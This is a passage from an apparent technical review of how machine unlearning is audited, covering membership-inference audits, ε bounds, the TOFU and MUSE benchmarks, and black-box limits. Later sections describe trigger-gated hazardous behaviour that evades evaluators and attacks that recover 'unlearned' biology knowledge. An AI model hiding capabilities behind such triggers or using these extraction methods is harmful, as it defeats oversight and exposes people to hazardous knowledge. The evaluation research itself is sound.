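The original model is known to have trained on the example, so the auditor tests whether the unlearned model can be told apart from one that never did. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, adapted LiRA for this test. In their version, U-LiRA, one group of shadow models trains on the example and then unlearns it, while the other group, as in LiRA, never trains on it. If unlearning worked perfectly, the two groups' curves would coincide and the auditor could only guess.

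Hayes and colleagues trained 256 classifiers, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images. They ran each unlearning method on 40 forget sets per classifier, each containing 200 images from a single class, which produced 10,240 unlearned models per method. Half of these served as shadow models and half as targets. For comparison, they also ran the strongest of the older attacks, which applies a single rule to every example.

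Before any unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. After the two best-performing unlearning methods, the older attack's accuracy fell below 55%, and someone who ran only that attack might conclude that the images were nearly forgotten. U-LiRA beat random guessing by a margin two to three times as large, even though the older attack had the advantage of learning its rule from the model it was attacking.

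The gap arises because the methods aim for an average. One of the two, SCRUB, pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones and stops when the model's accuracy there is close to its accuracy on similar unseen images. That can happen while the model is still too confident about some forgotten images and already too unsure about others. A single rule for all images misses these errors when they cancel out, but U-LiRA detects them because it uses a separate pair of curves for each image. Every method that Hayes and colleagues tested left some images more exposed than before. Retained images could also become more exposed, and after one method the attack did better on nearly 70% of those in the class the researchers examined.

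A model can also forget too much. When Hayes and colleagues made a language model unlearn random strings, the attack was weakest after two passes over the strings. By the tenth pass it was as accurate as before unlearning, because the model now gave the strings far lower probabilities than a model that had never seen them. This is a privacy leak, since it reveals that the strings were once in the data. It seems much less serious for hazardous knowledge, because being abnormally bad at virology doesn't make a model dangerous. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses "privacy" for whether the model reveals that the samples existed and "efficacy" for whether they are gone. A model fails retraining-indistinguishability if it falls short on either, so a high audit score alone doesn't show that the model still holds the forgotten material.

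U-LiRA can also miss incomplete forgetting. Hayes and colleagues constructed a case in which the scores after unlearning form two humps instead of one. The attack was right about 58% of the time when it fitted Gaussian curves to the scores, and nearly 80% when it fitted a more flexible curve. They add that it is easy to give a model such scores, even without retraining it, so a developer who knew which attack to expect could prepare for it.

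### From detection rates to ε

Certified removal caps the true-positive rate at e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ. Turning this around gives a lower bound:

ε ≥ ln((true positives − δ) / false positives)

Suppose an auditor identifies 20% of forgotten examples at a false-positive rate of 1%. If δ is negligible, ε must be at least ln(0.20 / 0.01) = ln 20, or about 3. The definition's other inequality gives a second lower bound, ln((1 − δ − false-positive rate) / (1 − true-positive rate)), which is about 0.2 here. The auditor reports the larger bound.

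These rates are estimates from a limited number of models. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme case in which an attack flags exactly one model and happens to be right. The observed false-positive rate is then zero and the formula gives an infinite ε, although a couple more trials could change that. Auditors therefore replace the observed rates with pessimistic ones, usually from the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion. The formula then gives an audit lower bound, the smallest ε compatible with the attack's success at a stated confidence. The table shows how this bound changes with the number of models when the observed rates stay at 20% and 1%.

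| Models of each kind | Correct detections | False alarms | ε is at least (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 2.8 |

The counts must come from independent runs. Two hundred guesses about 200 images in one unlearned model are not 200 independent trials, because anything unusual about that run affects all of them.

The auditor must also choose the threshold in advance. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) explains that the usual Clopper–Pearson calculation is valid only with a fixed threshold, and that a badly chosen one makes the bound needlessly low. Trying many thresholds on the same models and keeping the best result tends to overstate ε. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) made a similar selection among attacks in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, which scored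 a competition with nearly 1,200 teams. For each forgotten face photograph, they estimated ε under many attacks and kept the largest value, reasoning that a poor attacker's failure is weak evidence about unlearning. This is reasonable for ranking entries, but the resulting figures are estimates, not lower bounds with a known confidence.

Tramèr and colleagues used a membership-inference audit to refute a training method's claimed differential-privacy guarantee of ε = 0.21. They trained 100,000 small digit classifiers on a standard dataset and another 100,000 on the same data plus one mislabelled image. They chose a loss threshold using separate models, which they then discarded. The threshold flagged 4,922 of the models trained with the extra image and 174 of the others. These rates give an ε of about 3.3. After a very cautious allowance for sampling error, the lower bound was still 2.79,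 more than ten times the claimed value. A bug in the code had made the added noise too small by a factor equal to the batch size. The team estimated that 1,000 models would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

### An audit of whole forget sets

An auditor who makes one yes-or-no guess per model soon reaches a ceiling. Even after 100,000 models of each kind without a single mistake, a false-positive rate of about 1 in 27,000 would remain possible at 95% confidence, so the bound can't go above about 10.2. Sarmasarkar and colleagues get past this in their July 2026 audit by making many guesses about each model and bounding them jointly. Each run works as follows:

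1. The auditor sets aside a pool of candidate batches, each containing one or more examples.
2. A random draw puts half of the batches into the training data as the forget set and leaves the other half out. The part of the audit that makes the guesses doesn't see the draw.
3. The auditor trains a model on the retain set plus the drawn batches, then applies the unlearning procedure to those batches.
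4. Using only the unlearned model, the auditor names an equal number of batches as "forgotten" and as "never seen", and may abstain on the rest.
5. The number of correct guesses is the run's overlap score.

The guesses use curves like LiRA's, fitted beforehand on 50 separate train-and-unlearn runs. The auditor then averages the overlap scores from fresh runs.

A model retrained on the retain set alone contains no information about the draw, so guesses based on it would be right about half the time. If every unlearned model is within ε of that reference, then unlearned models from any two draws are within 2ε of each other. When δ is zero and M draws are possible, this limits the chance of naming the whole draw correctly:

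Pr[all correct] ≤ e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + M − 1)

With six batches, there are 20 ways to choose three. The auditor can name the right three at most 5% of the time at ε = 0, which is the rate expected by chance, and at most 28% of the time at ε = 1. For partly correct guesses, a similar calculation counts the draws that would have given the same overlap. The reported bound is the smallest ε that the observed average does not rule out at 95% confidence.

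Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They also tested a small network that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays. For the methods without a valid certificate, the image pool had 4,500 candidates, each a single image, and the auditor made guesses about 3,000 of them in each of ten runs. The forget pool was a random sample in one version and came from largely different classes than the retain set in the other. The second version is closer to removing a whole subject.

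| Method | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, by class | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based (Newton-type) step | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |
| Ascent on the forget set, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set only | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| Certified clipping (noisy fine-tuning) | about 0 | about 0 | not tested |

The Hessian-based method, used here outside the convex setting of its proof, had the highest score in the audit, 142.5, above those of methods with no formal guarantee. By the formula, a score that high requires a little over 70% of the 3,000 guesses to be right. The same success rate on a single image would imply an ε of only about 0.9, but ε covers the whole forget set, and modest evidence from thousands of images adds up. Likewise, a model might reveal very little about any one of 200 scientific papers and still be easy to tell apart from the retrained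 reference.

The reported bounds assume that δ is zero, while real certificates allow a small positive δ. Sarmasarkar and colleagues note that with thousands of candidates, even a δ of one in ten billion makes their formula useless. For the high scores, the weakness is probably more in the formula than in the evidence. Someone guessing from a retrained model would get about 1,500 of 3,000 right, give or take about 27. A score of 2,100, which the Hessian-based method reached on average over ten runs, would be practically impossible, and a tiny δ adds only a tiny chance of it.

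Adding more noise to the Hessian-based method lowered its audit score from 142.5 to 28.5 and then to 0.20, but accuracy on test images also fell, from 51% to 42% and then to 19%. A low audit score is therefore a reason to check whether the model still works.

### What a low score is worth

The attack found no leakage from the certified clipping method, which scored about 0 at every setting, including one with a nominal ε of 100,000. No audit could have contradicted a certificate that weak. The method may leak much less than its worst-case proof allows, or the attack may have failed to detect the leakage, and the audit results can't be used to tell which.

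There is good reason to suspect that the attack limited the certified methods' scores. Noise from these methods nearly hides the effect of a single image, so the auditor grouped the images into six batches of 750 and guessed the whole draw at once. With only 20 possible draws, perfect guesses in all 100 runs would have given a bound of only about 3. Grouping can lower the score sharply, as it did for forget-set ascent, which scored about 80 with 4,500 single images but at most 1.3 with nine batches of 500. Sarmasarkar and colleagues describe a "sharp separation" between certified methods and the rest, but part of it arises because they tested the two groups differently.

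The other certified method in the audit, rewind-to-delete, also received low scores. Its proof requires full-batch training, which produced a classifier that was only about 4% accurate on CIFAR-100 before unlearning, so there was little for unlearning to remove.

To find out how much the audit misses, Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested it on simple convex problems, where the auditor could fit curves directly to the model's weights. For a linear regression protected by added noise, the audit gave a bound of about 2.5, compared with a certified ε of 10. For a Newton-type method on a one-parameter problem, it gave about 2.3, compared with a certified ε of 100. An audit bound well below the certified ε is therefore normal even in easy cases, although some of the gap may exist because the certificates are looser than they need to be.

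The score of 0.17 for ascent on Shakespeare is harder to interpret. Fine-tuning on the retain set scored 16.06 on the same text with the same auditor, so the attack could detect something there. Ascent may have removed what this attack looks for. But ascent has no guarantee, and it scored about 80 or more on images, so the low score is no reason to trust it on another dataset, or against a better attack on this one. Tramèr and colleagues note a similar limit in their own audit. If their mislabelled image had failed to expose the bug, the claimed guarantee would still have been unconfirmed, because it covers every possible example.

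*SMI* (2026) argues that audits based on membership inference inevitably misjudge unlearning, because they test whether an example looks like training data, which is different from whether it has been unlearned. It proposes estimating, without shadow models, what share of the forget set now resembles data the model never saw. This takes far less computation, but it yields a forgetting rate rather than a bound on ε, so it cannot be used to check a certificate.

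### What the auditor needs

Sarmasarkar and colleagues call their auditor "black-box" because it runs the training and unlearning algorithms without looking inside them. It is still far more powerful than someone who can only query a finished model. It has the starting weights and the order of the training data, chooses the forget set, and can rerun training and unlearning any number of times. The six-batch test needed 50 calibration runs for each of the 20 possible draws, or 1,000 in all, before the 100 runs used for the test itself. One run of training and unlearning took 45 minutes to an hour on a single graphics card, and the whole set of experiments took about two weeks.

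Other audits have similar requirements. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) still relies on U-LiRA as the strongest test of individual examples, and reports training 1,280 models to run it on CIFAR-10. For a large language model, even one extra pretraining run may be infeasible.

All these runs test a procedure, and the verdict on any one model is much less certain. Hayes and colleagues examined one image that U-LiRA could usually identify as forgotten. They tested 100 unlearned models that differed only in the random order of their training data, and in ten of them the attack misclassified the image as one the model had never been trained on. A developer can average out this variation by repeating training and unlearning, but an outside examiner who receives one finished model cannot produce more to test.

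## How well do these audits work on language models?

Training a reference language model is practical if the forget set was used only in fine-tuning, which takes far less computation than pretraining. Two benchmarks from 2024, TOFU and MUSE, rely on this. The tester fine-tunes one copy of a pretrained model on the forget set and the retain set together, and another copy, the retrained reference, on the retain set alone. The reference is fair only if the pretraining data did not include the forget set, so TOFU uses invented facts and MUSE uses texts that the models were not pretrained on.

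### TOFU and "forget quality"

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built the *TOFU* benchmark by having GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. A model fine-tuned on all 200 must then forget 2, 10 or 20 of them.

GPT-4 also wrote a paraphrase of each right answer and five wrong answers in similar wording. One question concerns the genre in which Carmen Montenegro mainly writes. The right answer is historical fiction, and one of the wrong ones is romance. The benchmark compares their probabilities in a truth ratio:

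truth ratio = average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) ÷ P(paraphrased right answer)^(1/length)

Length is counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the exponent converts the probability of a whole answer into an average per token. If a model assigns the right answer an average probability of 0.6 per token and the wrong ones 0.3, the ratio is 0.5. A model with no information about the author should assign right and wrong answers about the same probability, so its ratio should be near 1. The formula uses a paraphrase of the right answer because fine-tuning makes the exact training wording unusually probable.

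Even the retrained reference has a spread of ratios, since some wrong answers simply sound more plausible than others. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares its spread with the unlearned model's. It finds D, the largest gap between the two models in the share of questions that fall below any given ratio. If 50% of the reference's ratios are below 0.8 but only 30% of the unlearned model's are, the gap at that point is 0.2. With n questions, the p-value is approximately:

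p = 2 · e^(−n·D²)

This is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call it "forget quality", and a high value counts as good forgetting.

A p-value measures how strong the evidence for a difference is, which depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the difference. With 40 questions, drawn from two authors, a gap of 0.2 gives a p-value of 0.40, which passes easily. With 400 questions, drawn from 20 authors, the same gap gives about 0.0000002. The benchmark's own checks show the same effect. A Llama-2-7B model that had learned about all the authors and forgotten nothing got a p-value of 0.0005 on the smallest forget set and about 10⁻¹⁹ on the largest.

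A model can also fail TOFU without knowing anything it was supposed to forget, because TOFU tests for a match with the reference model, as the retraining standard requires. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B had not been trained on any of the authors, yet it scored only 0.003 on the largest forget set, below the usual threshold of 0.05. The reference model had trained on the other 180 authors, which presumably taught it what answers of this kind look like.

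Maini and colleagues tried four simple unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the forget set. None reached a forget quality of 0.05 when the model had to forget two authors. On larger forget sets, some models scored well but became unusable. They warn that a model reduced to gibberish may pass because it can give right and wrong answers similarly low probabilities, although a network with random weights failed their check. They therefore report both forget quality and how well the model still works.

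They also concede that their test only approximates (ε, δ)-indistinguishability. It compares one unlearned model with one reference on one statistic, so passing the test does not bound ε.

### MUSE and forgetting too much

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) used real text in *MUSE*. For one of its two tasks, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on BBC news articles published after the model's release. They divided the articles at random into a forget set, a retain set and a third set that no model trained on.

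Their privacy test is a simple membership-inference attack, which scores each article by the loss on its least probable words. They summarise the result as an AUC (area under the curve), which has a convenient meaning here. Pick one forgotten article and one unseen article at random. The AUC is the probability that the forgotten one looks less familiar to the model. It should be about 0.5 for the reference, which trained on neither. The benchmark then computes:

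privacy leakage = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of reference) ÷ AUC of reference

If the reference model's AUC is 0.50, an unlearned model with an AUC of 0.20 has a leakage of −60%, which means the forgotten articles still look too much like training data. An AUC of 0.90 gives a leakage of +80%, which means they look even less like training data than articles the model never saw. Lee and colleagues accept leakage between −5% and +5%.

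An abnormally high loss reveals the alteration, as it did for the language model that had unlearned random strings. The reference model should predict one random set of BBC articles about as well as another. If a model predicts one set worse, something must have raised its loss on those articles in particular. Anyone who can see the model's probabilities and has some comparable articles can then work out which ones the developer tried to remove. Lee and colleagues give the example of a patient's record in a medical model, where identifying the record would link the patient to the disease.

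The table shows some of the results for the news articles. The question scores measure word overlap with the right answers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Questions on forgotten articles | Privacy leakage | Questions on retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained reference | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | +5.2% | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on the retain set | 31.0 | +108.1% | 27.3 |
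| Gradient ascent, with a penalty for changing predictions on the retain set | 50.2 | −96.1% | 44.8 |

The reference model scores 33.1 on questions about articles it never saw, so a score of 0 is about as far from the target as the original model's 63.9. Gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set nearly matches the reference on those questions, but by the privacy measure it has forgotten far too much. Plain gradient ascent has the best privacy score of the eight methods, but the resulting model can't answer anything. Its good score may partly depend on when training stopped, because gradient ascent gradually raises the loss on the forgotten articles, and the AUC can pass through the reference's value as the model goes from remembering too much to forgetting too much. On MUSE's other task, forgetting the Harry Potter books, no method's privacy score came closer to zero than −24.3%.

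A model can also match the reference on such a test with almost nothing removed. In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) retrained only the last layer of an image classifier. On a membership-inference measure, the resulting model was closer to the fully retrained reference than models produced by five established unlearning methods.

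### Fixed answers, and a missing reference

TOFU's score also depends on which wording of the right answer goes into the truth ratio. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used gradient ascent to make Llama-3.1-8B forget two TOFU authors. They report forget quality as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so 0 is the best score. Forget quality rose from −20.73 to −5.03 with the usual paraphrased answers, but it was −31.05 with the original answers. The model still recited some of the original answers word for word.

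A score of −5.03 means a p-value of about 0.00001, so TOFU's test correctly failed this model, but someone comparing methods could mistake the rise for progress. Another of their results is more worrying. One method, used to remove 20 authors, reached nearly the best possible forget quality and scored well on TOFU's measure of usefulness. Yet when asked for the profession of one forgotten author's father, the model produced "the the the the".

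Cho and colleagues propose a measure called FADE, which has no fixed answers. For each question, it draws 100 answers from each model and checks how probable the other model finds them:

FADE = average of ln(p_ref/p_unl) over the reference's answers + average of ln(p_unl/p_ref) over the unlearned model's answers

Here p_ref and p_unl are the probabilities that the reference model and the unlearned model give to an answer. FADE is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. Three reference models, trained with different random seeds and without the facts about that author's father, all still produced plausible answers. They gave "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" probabilities of about 15%, 41% and 18%. The five unlearned models gave it a probability of at most about one in a billion. None of the five unlearning methods reduced FADE to the level found between two reference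 models, and two of them increased it as unlearning went on.

The reference models also differed from one another, giving "a professional videographer" probabilities of about 30%, 6% and 0.2%. A tester with only one reference might therefore mistake ordinary variation between training runs for a failure to forget. FADE also tests only the questions someone thinks to ask, and it penalises polite refusals, which a safety team might well prefer to guesses.

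FADE still needs a retrained model as a reference, and preferably several. "Reference-specific" in the paper's title describes metrics tied to fixed answers or to a particular classifier, so the title is not an argument against using a retrained reference.

Some later work has dropped the retrained model. Yoon et al. name two 2025 papers, by Yuan et al. and Wuerkaixi et al., that use TOFU without it and count a failure to reproduce the answers as forgetting. RWKU, a 2024 benchmark for removing real-world knowledge, never had a retrained reference, and neither did WMDP. Other work has kept it. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026), for example, defines forget quality by comparison with a retrained model. Leaving out the retrained model saves a fine-tuning run, but without it evaluators can't tell that the right score on MUSE's forgotten news articles is about 33 and not 0.

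### Attacks on pretraining data

Neither benchmark covers pretraining data, which is much harder to audit. TOFU trains its models on each answer five times in a small dataset, whereas pretraining typically uses each document about once, among billions of others.

Early attacks on pretraining data barely worked. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five of them on the Pythia models, whose training data is public. The AUC, here and in the following studies, is the probability that an attack ranks a random training document above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Against the 12-billion-parameter model, the loss attack scored 0.516 on Wikipedia articles, and the best attack, which compares the model's loss with another model's, scored 0.579. Only computer code gave an AUC above 0.6.

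Duan and colleagues suggest two reasons. Language models train on so much data, and go through it only about once, that each document leaves little trace. Unseen documents also share a lot of text with the training data. In the average unseen biomedical paper they tested, 41% of the seven-word sequences also appeared in the training set.

Other researchers had reported much better results, but differences in date may explain some of them, because the training documents came from before a model's cutoff date and the unseen documents from after it. When Duan and colleagues did the same, comparing Wikipedia articles from before March 2020 with articles created from August 2023 onwards, the best attack's AUC on the same model rose from 0.579 to 0.796. The AUC rose because the attack could distinguish old articles from new ones, which mention new people and events. An auditor could easily make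 this mistake with a forget set of virology papers, because the obvious unseen papers to compare them with are newer. The AUC would then be high even for a retrained reference, which is a good reason to measure the reference too, as MUSE does.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested whether the early attacks were just too weak by running LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, at a much larger scale. They trained over 4,000 language models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters and used 128 of them as references in each attack. Against models trained for one pass on a typical amount of data, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, with no steady trend by size. Doubling the references to 256 improved it by only 0.2%. Ten passes over the data raised the AUC for one model to 0.797, but developers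 rarely pretrain that way. Stronger attacks detect some signal that the weak ones miss, but not enough to identify most documents reliably.

An experiment from October 2026 comes closest to testing pretraining data against a retrained reference. The Allen Institute for AI had published OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter language model, along with its training data and the exact order in which the data was used. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of that training with some new documents swapped in. They had paired candidate documents by source, length and difficulty, then inserted one from each pair at random. The institute's model is therefore almost exactly what their model would have been without the inserted documents.

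With that model as the reference, the AUC for documents inserted once was 0.767. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack identified 3.8% of them. A refined score and a separate threshold for each type of text raised this to 31.4%. Attacks without any reference stayed within 0.07 of chance. In unlearning terms, Banaei and colleagues' model has had nothing removed, and the institute's model is a nearly perfect reference. An examiner with both models could still fail to detect most individual documents.

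Whole collections are much easier to detect. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that the model had trained on one member of each pair. They needed 14 pairs when the reference was a model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was the published checkpoint from before the final stage. A forget set of 200 papers is large enough for any of these tests, if the examiner also has comparable papers that were definitely never used in training.

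The experiment favoured the attack in some ways. The documents were inserted during the last stage of training, and each began at the start of a block of text, as in the test. By the end of that stage, the measured effect of the earliest insertions had fallen by about four-fifths from its peak, so documents from the 4 trillion tokens of earlier training may well leave fainter traces unless they were repeated. Papers inserted more often were easier to find, and the attack could identify most of them individually after somewhere between four and eight repetitions.

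### What a score near chance is worth

Suppose a developer wants to remove 200 papers from a model's pretraining data and tests the result with an attack that needs no reference model. The AUC is 0.52 on the original model and 0.50 after unlearning. Perfect forgetting would give a score of 0.50, but the result is weak evidence of it because a procedure that changed nothing would have scored 0.52.

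Even that small drop could be chance. With 200 forgotten papers and 200 unseen ones, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.03, so either score could easily be off by 0.05. The developer would need about 3,300 papers of each kind to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an AUC of 0.52 from 0.50. The result is therefore almost as likely if unlearning did nothing as if it worked perfectly.

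The same AUC of 0.50 would be much more informative on MUSE's news articles, where the original model's AUC is close to 0 and the reference model's is 0.47. It would show that the attack's signal had almost disappeared, though this can also happen because the model has collapsed, as the gradient-ascent model did.

### Membership and knowledge

Even a perfect membership test would not measure what a model knows. A common shortcut is to give the model the beginning of a text and see whether it continues word for word, on the assumption that only a model trained on the text could do so. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested the assumption as follows:

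1. They pretrained a model and collected 50-token passages whose second half it could reproduce exactly from the first.
2. They deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data.
3. They trained a new model from scratch on what remained.

The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages. Some of these passages had near-duplicates in the data, some survived in shorter fragments, and others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting. When Liu and colleagues also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the design on an OLMo 2 model and found that many of the memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate, which tends to exist in many slightly different copies.

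A retrained reference might also complete a text correctly, so a correct completion does not prove that unlearning failed. The audit's result also depends on where the developer draws the boundary of the forget set. If the developer deletes 200 papers but leaves their preprints and long quotations in the retain set, the reference may still reproduce parts of the papers. Liu and colleagues also showed that someone can deliberately exploit the boundary. They fine-tuned models to complete a chosen text using only data that shared no long sequence of words with it.

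Membership tests can also make the opposite error and miss a text that the model has learned from. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) calls exact membership "a blurred target" in natural language, partly because a paraphrase can keep the sensitive information without matching the original. Duan and colleagues measured this by replacing 5% of the tokens in training documents with others of similar meaning. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of unseen documents, their best attack flagged only 4% of the altered arXiv papers and 8% of the altered Wikipedia articles. The altered documents were thus flagged less often than unseen ones, although they contained nearly the same information as the originals.

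A model that was trained on a document can't necessarily reproduce it. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' attack flagged most strongly as training data for one model, the attack was right about 713. Yet extracting even the easiest of those with 90% confidence would have taken about 230,000 attempts. This result covers only verbatim text, so a model might still have learned a fact from a document it can't recite.

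Training on some documents also changes how a model handles related ones. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the log-probability of arXiv papers that were never inserted still rose by an average of 0.042 per token. Inserted papers gained only 0.023 more than their partners, so most of their improvement came from training on other documents, probably similar papers. Some of that improvement may come from style and formatting, but subject knowledge can spread in the same way. A model could therefore pass every membership test on the 200 virology papers and still contain knowledge of the methods they describe.

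## Why can black-box tests not show that hazardous knowledge is gone?

An examiner who worries about virology, and not about particular papers, could skip membership tests and question the model directly. Suppose a developer claims that a model no longer knows how to make a virus more transmissible. The examiner asks thousands of questions on the subject and never gets a useful answer. This doesn't establish the developer's claim, for three reasons:

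1. Retraining-indistinguishability is a property of all the models a procedure might produce, and the examiner has only one of them.
2. The examiner asks a limited number of questions, while users could ask practically anything.
3. Two models can give the same answers although their weights hold different knowledge.

Having only one model is a serious problem for the retraining standard but a minor one for safety. The limited number of questions and the hidden contents of the weights are problems for both.

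### One model out of many

Suppose an unlearning procedure works in nine runs out of ten and leaves the model unchanged in the tenth. This procedure falls far short of the standard, because retraining would never return the original model, so δ would have to be at least 0.1. But an examiner who receives one model has a 90% chance of getting one from a successful run, and testing that model can't reveal that other runs fail. To rule out a failure rate of 1% at 95% confidence, the examiner would need about 300 independently unlearned models with no failures among them.

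*Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) explains that researchers usually compare models' outputs instead of their parameters, which tests only consequences of the definition. If the outputs clearly differ from those of retrained models, the procedure fails the standard, but the lack of a clear difference shows only that it meets one of the standard's many consequences.

*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) points out that even retraining from scratch can't demonstrate unlearning to an outside observer. The retrained model may still answer questions about virology, and an outsider can't tell where its answers came from. Conversely, a filter could make an unchanged model look as if it had unlearned. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) challenges the common assumption that when a model's output looks like unlearning, the model itself has changed to match.

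A safety team checking for hazardous knowledge wants to know about the particular model it is about to release, and it can test that model. It has no reason to care whether the same removal procedure would have failed on another run. The remaining question is whether asking the model questions can establish what it knows.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose the examiner draws 3,000 questions at random and none of them gets a hazardous answer. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^3,000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the examiner can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. (As a rule of thumb, n clean trials give a limit of 3/n.)

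That is useful, but at a rate of 0.1%, a service that answers a million such questions a day could still give 1,000 hazardous answers. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million questions without a hazardous answer, and a reliable way to grade the responses.

The limit also applies only to questions drawn in the same way as the test questions. Suppose a model gives hazardous answers only when the prompt contains one particular 40-bit string, such as eight random characters from an alphabet of 32. There are about 1.1 trillion such strings, so an examiner who tries a million at random has less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding the right one. A user who knows the string gets hazardous answers every time.

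*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) turns this into a theorem. It compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically unless the prompt contains a trigger. Let q be the probability that a random test question contains the trigger, m the number of questions, and R the difference in risk between the two models once people are using them. Whatever method the examiner uses to estimate the risk, its expected error for at least one of the models is at least:

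(R/4) · (1 − q)^m

With the 40-bit string and a million questions, (1 − q)^m is almost 1, so the expected error is at least a quarter of the whole difference. The theorem covers an examiner who draws questions at random. One who chooses each question based on earlier answers might do better.

Determined users won't ask the same questions as the examiner, and several recent experiments suggest that even ordinary changes to the questions can change the result. This is a more practical worry than a secret password that unlocks the knowledge, since there is no reason to think ordinary unlearning creates one.

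### Asking again, asking differently

A chatbot usually picks each word at random, according to the probabilities its model assigns. Many unlearning benchmarks instead take the most probable word every time, which hides any answer that comes second. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured what happens when someone keeps asking. They used a small Llama model and the invented authors of TOFU, and estimated how often at least one of k random answers would contain the right information:

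| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Retrained reference | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a common method that trains a model to make the answers it is meant to forget less probable. After NPO, the share of questions with a leak rose from about a fifth to about three-quarters. A rise like this is unsurprising, since an answer with a 1% chance on each attempt has a 72% chance of appearing at least once in 128 attempts.

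However, the retrained reference still reached 62.2% without ever training on these authors. Its successes must be guesses, helped by questions that have only a few plausible answers. A retrained model would therefore also produce most of what looks like leakage from the NPO model. Repeated sampling did expose a real difference, because the gap between the two models grew from 3.7 percentage points with one answer to 12.3 with 128. But a tester without the reference would have attributed the whole 74.5% to failed unlearning.

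Even a model retrained without the relevant text can produce the correct answer if it is sampled enough times. One question about the MUSE news articles asks which bus route will replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The retrained model's most probable answer was a meaningless string of codes, but its 64 random answers included the correct number, 669.

RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, repeatedly samples answers from the model, adds any leaking answers to the forget set and trains on them again. Its result is so far below the reference that it fails the retraining standard by being too low rather than too high, although a safety team would probably welcome that result.

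The team also tested Zephyr-7B after RMU, the method introduced with the WMDP questions. Repeated sampling reveals little on multiple-choice questions, because random guessing among four options has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts. Free-form answers are more informative. The RMU model's answers clearly revealed more with more attempts when sampling was highly random, but almost nothing when it was nearly deterministic. No retrained reference model exists for WMDP, so we don't know how much a model without the knowledge would have revealed by guessing.

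Rewording has a similar effect. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) tested models on RWKU, the benchmark of real-world knowledge, with nine paraphrases of each question and with unrelated questions placed before it. Scoring each model by its worst case raised its accuracy on "forgotten" facts by 6–28%, depending on the unlearning method. The model that had unlearned nothing also gained 17%, so part of the increase comes from giving a model more chances.

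Harder prompting can separate models that look the same under plain questions. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, applied several methods to Llama-3-8B, which originally answered 69% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. RMU brought this down to 25% and a variant of NPO called simNPO to 26%. The researchers then tried a range of attacks, including related passages and example questions placed before the real one, and conversations designed to wear down a model's refusals. They recorded the highest accuracy that any attack achieved. For RMU it was 28%, and for simNPO it was 60%. (One of the attacks needs the model's weights, so someone with only query access might not reach 60%.)

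RMU's resistance came with worse performance on harmless questions. The original model scored 100% on 100 safe, expert-level biology questions close in subject to the hazardous ones, while the RMU model scored 26%. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge also fell, from 60% to 40%.

### Asking in another language

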